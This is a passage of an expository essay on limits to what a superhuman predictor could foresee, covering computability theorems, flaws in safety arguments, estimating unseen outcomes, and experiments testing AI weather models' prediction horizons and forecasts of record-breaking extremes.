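In a related result from 2008, the physicist David Wolpert proved that no two devices that answer yes or no can each predict the other, whatever the laws of physics. To predict the other in his sense, a device must have one setting that makes its answer always match the other's and another that makes its answer always the opposite. Suppose two devices, A and B, could both do this. If A is set to match B and B is set to give the opposite of A's answer, their answers would have to be both the same and different, so at least one device must fail.

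The proof assumes that the two devices can have any combination of settings, but places no limit on their speed or memory. It allows A to predict B perfectly if B can't predict A perfectly. It also allows each to predict the other most of the time.

A predictor may also be unable to determine how far ahead it can predict. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no agent can compute its own prediction horizon for every chaotic environment, but only sketches a proof. At most, the argument shows that no single method works in every environment, so an agent might misjudge its horizon in an unfamiliar system. An agent that knows a system's Lyapunov exponent and its own measurement error can still estimate its horizon from the usual formula.

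Even an ideal agent has trouble with environments that contain other strong predictors. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical model of the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as it observes the world. But no computer could run AIXI itself, so the environments it considers exclude any that contain another AIXI. It also can't represent itself as part of its surroundings. A 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and co-authors allows an agent to reason about environments that contain its equals.

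Real AI systems are computable, so they have only a practical version of this blind spot. A system can't run a complete copy of a rival its own size in real time while doing other work. If the rival is also simulating the system, the copy has to contain a copy of the system, which has to contain a copy of the rival, and so on without end. The system therefore has to use a rougher model of the rival, much as a shopkeeper can expect a competitor to match a price cut without knowing how its managers will decide. Such models can give sensible probabilities in familiar situations, but they are least reliable when the rival meets something new or has a reason to be unpredictable.

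### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Turing, Moore and Wolpert proved theorems, which hold wherever their assumptions do. But much of the computational difficulty that people expect to limit a superhuman predictor is only conjectured.

Suppose engineers want to know whether any combination of a plant's 60 switches opens two valves that must never be open together. There are about a billion billion combinations, and every extra switch doubles the number. Computer scientists study such problems in a standard form called 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether each of *n* variables can be set to yes or no so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition involves three of the variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, which is that, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(*cn*)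 steps in the worst case.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof produced by AI, and Anthropic released its own soon after. Lance Fortnow explained the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows in proportion to *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted a simpler, self-contained proof by late November, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

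Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, such as finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another. Those arguments no longer work, although Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true. He adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous problems, including finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

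The refutation doesn't help the engineers with their switches either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless there are at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, a number about 39,000 digits long. A conjectured limit can therefore be disproved without improving anyone's forecasts. The case is still a reason to doubt arguments that a superhuman predictor could never solve some problem because experts believe it is hard.

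AI has also produced a theorem about fluids. Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A real fluid keeps moving after the solution breaks down, so the proof shows a limit on how well the equations describe fluids. It does not show that fluid motion is undecidable, and it does not reduce how far ahead we can forecast the weather.

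### How much the limits matter in practice

Genewein and colleagues conclude that theoretical limits on a superintelligence may be "quite vacuous", because approximate answers often work well. They give the example of chess, where perfect play would require a search too large for any computer, yet existing programs play extremely well. To show that a limit matters in practice, someone would have to prove that a problem is hard to solve even approximately, and theorists know much less about that question.

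This is convincing as an argument about ability. It also supports optimism about foresight, because a sensible probability is an approximate answer, and the proofs of undecidability depend on exactness or unlimited time. Moore's result about the particle is therefore little obstacle to a planner who only needs to know that a slope is dangerous.

The argument is weaker for rare disasters. A chess program that misjudges one position in a thousand is still an excellent player, but a planner with the same error rate could fail to notice that a plan would poison a river. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it. An engineer can test a simplified model of a bridge against a full calculation for a few loads and then add a safety margin. A planner about to release a new organism into a lake has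 no full calculation to check the model against, and will learn how good it was only after the release.

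## Theory: estimating the risk of what is not on the list

A predictor can't give an explicit probability to an outcome it has never thought of, but it can estimate how likely it is to have overlooked something, for example from how often similar calculations have turned out wrong.

### When the safety argument has a flaw

A safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg write the full probability as a sum of two parts:

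P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) · P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) · P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total is

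10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second part. If the report's authors refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would barely change. The same formula applies to the wartime calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

One in a thousand may be too low an estimate for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper faced the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. This is a rough guide, because many flaws never lead to a retraction and physicists may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers.

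One of their examples is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of a flaw, more than a million times the risk it was meant to bound.

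The safety argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had run for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

Doubt about an argument could lower a moderate probability as easily as raise it, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify an estimate that low.

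A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed. Without some limit on that probability, the formula could be used to rule out any action, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. This is sensible, but it relies on the predictor's judgment of what is plausible, which is unreliable if the predictor's model leaves out the relevant mechanism.

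### Which flaws would a superhuman predictor avoid?

An argument can fail in its calculations, in its model of the particular situation, or in the general theory behind the model. A superhuman predictor might almost never make an error in calculation. But the physicist Lord Kelvin made no such error when he wrongly estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody had yet discovered that radioactivity heats the Earth from within.

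Independent arguments reduce the chance of a fatal flaw. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate. Even if one did not, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that reasoning failed too, the survival of very dense stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Three independent arguments that each had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing would all fail only once in a billion cases. But if all three relied on an assumption with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, they would all fail at least once in 10,000 cases. Many copies of one AI system could check each other's arithmetic perfectly and still share such an assumption.

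### Estimating how much is unseen

Statisticians have a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new from data alone. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it while working on German codes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Suppose a naturalist catches 200 moths in a meadow, and eight of them are the only members of their species in the catch. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is

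(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of observations) = 8/200 = 4%

This works because the next moth should be about as likely to be new as a moth picked at random from the 200 and compared with the other 199. That moth's species is missing from the other 199 only if it appears once in the whole catch, which is true of eight of the 200 moths.

The method needs no list of undiscovered species, but its precision is limited. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) found that the method's average squared error can be as large as about 0.62/*n* for *n* observations. With 200 moths, the typical error could be up to 5.6 percentage points. To guarantee a typical error of no more than 0.1 percentage points, the naturalist would need about 620,000 moths. Even when the estimate is zero, undiscovered species may remain.

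The estimate also covers only the total probability of everything unseen, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) distinguishes from the probability of any one unseen outcome. The naturalist can't use the 4% to predict whether the next new species will eat the crops.

With a new technology, the method fails for a more basic reason, which is that past observations come from a different distribution. The usual form of the problem, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes it, assumes that every observation is a random draw from the same unknown distribution. Suppose a garage has recorded 2,000 faults in petrol cars, two of which were of kinds it saw only once. The estimated chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is 0.1%. If the next car is the garage's first electric one, its battery can fail in ways that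 no petrol car can, so the 0.1% does not apply to it, however many petrol cars the mechanics have repaired.

A forecaster could instead treat each past technology as one observation and count how many brought a serious surprise. This at least uses relevant evidence, and could show the garage that its 0.1% is far too low. But there have been far fewer new technologies than faulty cars, and they are not random draws from one population. The estimate would also depend on whether the forecaster grouped electric cars with other cars or with other battery-powered machines.

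### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists typically overlook serious rivals to their best theories. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he gives the example of mechanics, which passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to modern physics. The evidence available while each theory was dominant also supported its later replacements, which nobody had thought of yet. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have rivals of the same kind.

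Many philosophers think the bare possibility of an unconceived rival is no reason to doubt a successful theory. Philip Kitcher's reply was "give us a rival explanation", so that people can judge how serious it is. Stanford goes further than a bare possibility by supporting his claim with a historical record. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that this record does not show that currently accepted theories have plausible unconceived rivals.

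The best reply on behalf of a superhuman predictor may come from Stanford's own explanation of the pattern. In a passage quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, he attributes it to "our cognitive constitutions or faculties", which are poor at exhausting the alternatives. A mind with better faculties might think of many more alternatives, so the human record could lead us to overestimate how often it would be wrong because it had missed one.

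Old theories also still work where people have tested them. Engineers can safely design a bridge with Newton's laws, even though physicists have replaced his theory of gravity. A rival theory that nobody has thought of is dangerous to a planner only if it predicts a different outcome for the plan, which is most likely when the plan involves conditions in which the current theory hasn't been tested.

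### Knowledge that does not exist yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. Mises Wire sets out his argument in three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step rests on the idea that anyone who could have explained in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have made the discovery, so it would not have been a future one. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper later offered a proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a "calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

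The proof concerns self-prediction, so it does not rule out a more capable predictor anticipating what people will discover. A forecaster can also predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be, which is often all a planner needs. If chemists have tested 10,000 plant extracts and found 20 poisons, they can expect about two among the next 1,000 similar extracts, even though they can't yet describe those poisons.

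Popper's point still matters when a planner is about to take a step it can't reverse, because the planner may learn only later a fact that would have changed its decision. Waiting or running a small trial can be worthwhile even if the planner has already drawn every conclusion it can from its current data.

### How much can a strong reasoner learn from a little data?

In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people greatly underestimate how much a strong reasoner could infer. In the story, stars flicker in a pattern that encodes a series of images from another universe, the first of which contains about four million bits. People much cleverer than today's have ten years to study each image. By the third they have worked out much of the other universe's physics, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

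Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that inference has a limit but thinks it is very far away. On average, one bit of data can at best halve the range of possibilities. Twenty such bits could therefore pick out one theory from about a million equally likely ones, and a single image contains far more than twenty bits.

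The computational physicist titotal, in *could a superintelligence deduce*, replies that most of those bits contain no information about gravity. Two falling apples show no visible pull towards each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, and the slightest breeze would hide that movement. The footage would look the same if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, and after 2,000 frames another one adds almost no information. To measure the attraction between objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. Titotal accepts that an AI could find the laws of physics much faster than people did, given the same experiments.

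Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others, which is easier to defend than saying the apple would establish it. The theory's history gives him some support. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) note that Einstein started from abstract principles and only then looked for observations to test the theory. They doubt that current AI systems can do the same. But they also see evidence against any fundamental limit on AI's creativity in its surprising mathematical constructions, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

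A direct test would be to train a model only on old texts and see whether it finds later theories. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes how Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried this with texts from before 1900. When told about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the model has only 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. That is small for a language model, so its failure is weak evidence about what a strong reasoner could do.

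### Two theories that agree until the regime changes

Suppose a predictor has excellent records of objects falling and flying through the air on Earth, but no other data about gravity. Newton's theory and general relativity both fit the records. The table shows where their predictions differ, in arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree).

| Question | Newton's theory | General relativity | Evidence needed |
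|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does a dropped apple accelerate? | 9.8 m/s² | The same, to about one part in a billion | The records the predictor already has |
| How much does Mercury's orbit turn each century, beyond the effect of the other planets? | 0 arcseconds | 43 arcseconds | Long telescope records |
| How much does starlight bend when it grazes the sun? | 0.87 arcseconds | 1.75 arcseconds | Photographs of stars during a solar eclipse |

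The existing records are enough to answer the first question for any practical purpose. They can't answer the third, because both theories fit them equally well but make predictions about starlight that differ by a factor of two. More thinking could reveal this difference, but only a new observation could show which theory is right.

People can have the decisive data and still misread them, as astronomers did with Mercury. They had earlier proposed an unseen planet to explain an irregularity in the orbit of Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. A superhuman reasoner might have recognised much sooner that Newton's theory of gravity was wrong.

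Suppose that a plan is safe if Newton is right about starlight and disastrous if Einstein is. A predictor that gives general relativity only a 1% probability will forecast a 1% chance of disaster. The planner in the earlier example would reject a plan at 0.1%, so it would stop or wait for an eclipse. A predictor that has never considered general relativity will forecast no risk. If Yudkowsky is right that a strong reasoner would at least consider the theory, such a reasoner could avoid this disaster without new data.

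This works only if the predictor can give its theories sensible probabilities. Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data, and for almost any plan, at least one of them will predict disaster. Preferring simple theories has worked well in fundamental physics. But Shalyt and colleagues warn that much of chemistry and biology may have no simple underlying theory, in which case simplicity would be a poor guide to what happens when someone releases a new organism into a lake.

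A regime that people have never created may already have occurred in nature. Cosmic rays had struck the moon for billions of years before anyone built a collider, and a superhuman predictor might find many other such natural experiments in data people already have. For an organism with genes that have never existed together, the closest natural experiment may be too different to help. The predictor would then have to learn from a trial in a closed tank, but the tank might lack a species that the organism would wipe out in the lake.

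## Experiments: have AI weather models moved the prediction horizon?

Weather is the best natural test of whether a better predictor can push back a theoretical limit. Physicists know the equations well, the atmosphere is chaotic, detailed records cover decades, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks, partly because of Lorenz's 1969 argument that small errors spread to larger scales. Machine-learning models now score better on most standard measures than the best physics-based models, which solve equations for the forces and flows in the air.

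AI weather models also need far less processor time than physics-based models. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports that a set of three-day forecasts took 16 hours of processor time with the AI model Pangu-Weather and 2,900 hours with a physics-based model of similar resolution.

### How an AI weather model works

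Most of these models work in much the same way:

1. Developers take about 40 years of past global weather, reconstructed by combining observations with a physics-based model.
2. They divide the record into pairs of states a fixed interval apart, usually between 6 and 24 hours.
3. They adjust a neural network until, given the first state in a pair, it comes close to producing the second.
4. To make a forecast, they give the network today's weather and then feed each output back in as the next input. A network with a 24-hour step reaches day ten in ten steps.

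Meteorologists usually score a forecast by comparing a map of the predicted departures from normal for the date with a map of the actual departures. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and meteorologists conventionally call a forecast skilful while the score stays above 0.6.

Experts did not expect this method to work so well. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past weather would take 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate was for a forecaster who searches the record for a near copy of today's weather and sees what followed. Neural networks instead learn general relationships between one state and the next, and can apply what happened in one region to another. The estimate therefore gave little indication of what a better method could do.

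### Month-long hindcasts

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026; first released in 2025) is the boldest challenge to the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, Google's AI weather model, to make hindcasts, which are forecasts for dates already past. They ran the model for two days from the reconstructed weather and compared the result with what had happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state contributed to the error, adjusted those numbers slightly and ran the model again. After up to 100 rounds, they lengthened the run by three days and repeated the process.

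They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error at day ten fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the process to 32 days. The hindcasts of large-scale pressure patterns then stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and still had some detectable skill at 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

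The procedure uses the following month's weather to choose the starting state, so it can't yet be used to forecast. It can show that a better starting state exists, but not how to find one in advance. When Vonich and Hakim applied the average of all their adjustments to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%.

They present the result as proof that suitable starting states exist. They argue that if GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for a month from some starting state, the atmosphere is probably at least that predictable at large scales. But an adjusted starting state could also succeed because it cancels GraphCast's mistakes. Similarly, a slow clock set ahead in the morning can be right at noon, even though the morning setting was wrong.

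To check for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, which has a different design. The day-four error fell by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, so the comparison may understate how much of the correction was real. Even so, a large part of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

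Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthens this doubt. They left the starting state alone and slightly adjusted GraphCast itself, again using the weather that followed. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87%. A close match with past weather is therefore poor evidence that anyone has found the true starting state.

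They then accepted changes to the starting state only if the changes helped both models. The improvement from changing the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31% for GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather. So some of the correction carries over to another model, although both models could share the same errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they cannot separate real correction from overfitting. Overfitting means matching chance features of particular data instead of a pattern that would hold elsewhere.

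### The missing butterfly effect

Another way to look for a limit is to start several forecasts from almost identical states and watch them diverge. Selz and Craig (2026) did this with six AI models and ICON, a German physics-based model, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* The starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in measuring the atmosphere.

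In the most detailed ICON simulation, the energy of the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold within twelve hours. The growth began around storms and heavy rain and then spread to larger scales. None of the AI models reproduced this process. In some, the differences grew slowly from the start. In others, they grew faster, but because of rounding errors and other numerical noise. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

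In ICON, reducing the starting error eventually stopped helping, and forecasts reached a limit of about 12 to 13 days. But in the AI models without numerical noise, each reduction extended the forecast range further, as if better measurement could extend it indefinitely.

This hardly affects today's forecasts, because their starting errors are much larger, and errors of that size grow at similar rates in both kinds of model. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, an AI model can forecast well while giving a false impression of how much forecasts would improve with better measurements.

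Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question, but Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly. If so, the AI models' slow error growth could be closer to the truth. Nobody can settle this by direct observation, because that would require an exact copy of the Earth and the solar system with one tiny change, as Selz and Craig explained in their 2023 study.

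### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also reversed the training pairs, and a network learned to produce yesterday's weather from today's. This is odd because backcasting, as they call it, should be practically impossible, much as nobody can tell from a cup of milky coffee where the milk went in. Friction and mixing erase small differences over time, so a backward calculation has to magnify them again, along with every tiny error. In Lorenz's simple three-variable model of chaos, published in 1963, errors grow about 16 times faster backwards than forwards.

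Yet the backcasts stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for an otherwise identical forecasting network, and neither network reproduced the butterfly effect.

To find the cause, the researchers used the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small-scale processes such as those in clouds. They generated the data themselves, so they could control how much detail each network received. They trained 12 networks of the same design, varying the direction of time, the length of the time step and whether the data included the fast variables. The table compares the original equations with the networks trained on the least and the most detail. Its doubling times are calculated from the measured growth rates using the researchers' scale, in which one unit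 of the system's time represents about five days.

| | Original equations | Slow variables only, longest step | All variables, shortest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a tiny error in the slow variables to double | About 4 hours | About 30 hours | About 3 hours |
| Error in forecasts of the slow variables | – | About 7 times smaller | About 7 times larger |
| Prediction backwards in time | Breaks down | Works for a while | Breaks down |
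| Butterfly-like error growth | Yes | No | Yes |

The network that had seen everything behaved most like the real system, but it was much worse at forecasting the slow variables.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain this by coarse-graining, the removal of fine detail from the training data. The average effect of small, fast processes helps to steer large weather patterns, and errors in predicting these processes grow quickly and spread to larger scales. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect, but the data contain no small-scale motion in which errors could grow quickly. Coarse-graining also removes much of the friction and mixing that make the past hard to recover, which explains why backcasting works.

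The researchers looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, whose developers released separate versions with forecast steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1 hour, error growth more closely resembled the butterfly effect, and the skilful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0 days.

The number of steps could also explain this drop. The 24-hour version reaches day nine in nine steps, while the one-hour version needs 216, and each step can add an error. The developers intended the shorter steps only to fill in the hours between longer ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also report that the one-hour version produced unrealistic fine detail and could behave unphysically near the poles. The Lorenz 96 experiment is better evidence because it separates the effect of the number of steps from that of the missing variables. When a network was trained only on the slow variables,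 its errors still grew slowly at the shortest step, doubling in about 27 hours.

### Is averaging the real cause?

Selz and Craig have a different explanation. The training data are only estimates of past weather, with errors about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in their test. Many slightly different atmospheres are consistent with the same estimate, so a network trained to minimise its average error does best by predicting roughly the average of what would follow from all of them. A disturbance a thousand times smaller than the uncertainty hardly changes that average.

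Hassanzadeh and colleagues have several pieces of evidence against this as the main cause:

- All 12 Lorenz 96 networks minimised squared error, which favours the average outcome. The ones trained on complete or nearly complete data still had butterfly-like growth.
- Diffusion models, which generate one possible outcome instead of an average, also lack the butterfly effect.
- The effect was missing from networks trained on a simplified climate simulation, whose data contain no measurement errors.

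The Lorenz 96 result is less decisive than it appears. With complete data, each state has only one possible successor, so there is nothing to average. Removing the fast variables makes the next state uncertain, and averaging could then be part of how a network learns to ignore them. The diffusion models and the climate simulation are harder to reconcile with Selz and Craig's explanation. In both explanations, the cause is gaps or errors in the training data, so a larger network trained on the same data would probably not recover the butterfly effect.

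### Longer forecasts and a disputed limit

AI has made useful forecasts better and longer, but the location of the final limit is less clear than before. The estimates also measure different things:

| Evidence | What marks the end of the forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Selz and Craig's physics-based simulations | Nearly identical forecasts have drifted a set distance apart | 12–13 days |
| Selz and Craig's AI models without numerical noise | The same | No limit found |
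| Vonich and Hakim's adjusted hindcasts | The match with the real weather falls below 0.6 | 27.5 days |

Other physics-based simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite gave a prediction horizon of about 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. Physics World reported an estimate from researchers in Miami that forecasts might eventually reach about 129 days, but probably no further.

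Researchers may disagree partly because they are asking about different features of the weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the two-week limit applies to predicting the complete state of the atmosphere, and that slowly changing patterns have a longer horizon. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) makes the related criticism that most AI weather models are trained to reproduce every detail of the map, including details that become unpredictable, and that beyond two weeks their forecasts drift towards smooth maps little better than the long-term average.

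Models designed for longer ranges can avoid some of these problems. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used one AI model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather, then trained another on it to forecast weeks ahead in a single step. The second model's forecasts were comparable in skill to those of the European weather centre's long-range system, and they improved with more artificial data.

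These results are mostly encouraging for a planner. A better choice of what to model produced forecasts that experts had thought unattainable, without tracking every cloud. A superhuman predictor might find similar improvements in fields less studied than the weather. But the standard scores depend mainly on accuracy about large patterns, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing smaller-scale detail is part of why AI weather models struggle with extremes unlike any in their data.

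## Experiments: AI weather models in conditions never recorded

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather, so they may have nothing to base a forecast on when a gray swan occurs, meaning an extreme event that is physically plausible but absent from the record. Physics-based models can in principle simulate such an event because the equations they solve are not limited to recorded conditions. Results from tests published in 2025 and early 2026 were mostly unfavorable to the AI models. In October 2026, three groups reported that newer AI models forecast many record-breaking events and cyclones better than the leading physics-based ensemble, but researchers still disagree about how much this proves.

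### Training without strong cyclones

One way to create an unprecedented event is to delete its precedents. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model cheap enough to train many times. They prepared five versions of the weather record for 1979–2015:

- the full record;
- a version without strong tropical cyclones (roughly Category 3 to 5), which removed a quarter of the data;
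- a version with a quarter of the data removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept;
- a version without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- a version without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

The researchers trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The removed cyclones had pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa), and the test cyclones' pressures fell below 970 hPa.

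In 2023 the winds of Hurricane Lee strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. Networks trained on strong cyclones forecast this about a day late, but almost all their forecasts reached Category 5. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and none had its central pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. Nothing in the output indicated that these forecasts were wrong. The other test cyclones gave similar results. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, the networks trained without strong cyclones weakened it towards the strengths in that data.

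Standard scores did not reveal the problem, because the networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. Their training data even included storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's, but these did not help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, while the other storms get theirs from temperature contrasts in the air, so low pressure comes with different winds in each.

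The test was severe because the networks had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5 storms with no examples in between. A real gray swan might exceed the record by much less. The test also covered only one model and one kind of storm, though Sun and colleagues expect similar models to have the same weakness.

The networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better in that ocean. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they were about as accurate as the networks trained on the full record. They had apparently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans.

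### Rain with precedents elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, up to 259.5 mm of rain fell in a day in the United Arab Emirates, reportedly a national record. Dubai Airport received a year and a half's worth of rain, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier). GraphCast, an AI weather model, forecast the storm up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the highest in its training data for that region.

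*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this success to translocation, in which a model applies to one region what it learned from similar events in another. Extrapolation would mean predicting a strong event from weaker ones. Hassanzadeh said in Smart Cities Dive (2026) that AI models can forecast an event with no precedent in one region if it "occurred once in a while in another region". One storm can't show how reliably translocation works, but the result is consistent with the cyclone experiment.

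### Hundreds of thousands of broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on far more events. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into cells about 28 km across. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then counted the cases in 2020 that broke these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. A single heatwave can break many records because it covers many cells.

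They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, FuXi, with HRES, the European weather centre's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all 2020 weather, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller errors on temperature at most lead times. On the record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The pattern was the same in 2018. Zhang said in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

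### Why a forecast of the average misses records

Each AI model in that test gives a single forecast. Its developers trained it to keep the average error small, so the forecast is roughly the average of what might happen and therefore understates extremes.

Suppose the best possible forecast for a summer afternoon, made five days ahead, is that 34, 36, 38, 40 and 42°C are equally likely. The average of these temperatures is 38°C, and the local record is 39°C.

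| Actual temperature | Margin over the record | Error of the 38°C forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 34°C | – | 4° too high |
| 36°C | – | 2° too high |
| 38°C | – | None |
| 40°C | 1° | 2° too low |
| 42°C | 3° | 4° too low |

The record is broken on 40% of such afternoons, but the forecast is never a record. The forecast error also grows with the margin by which the record is broken. The forecaster has made full use of everything that can be known, yet this pattern makes it look unable to predict values beyond the record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond the record* that errors growing with the margin do not prove that a model cannot extrapolate.

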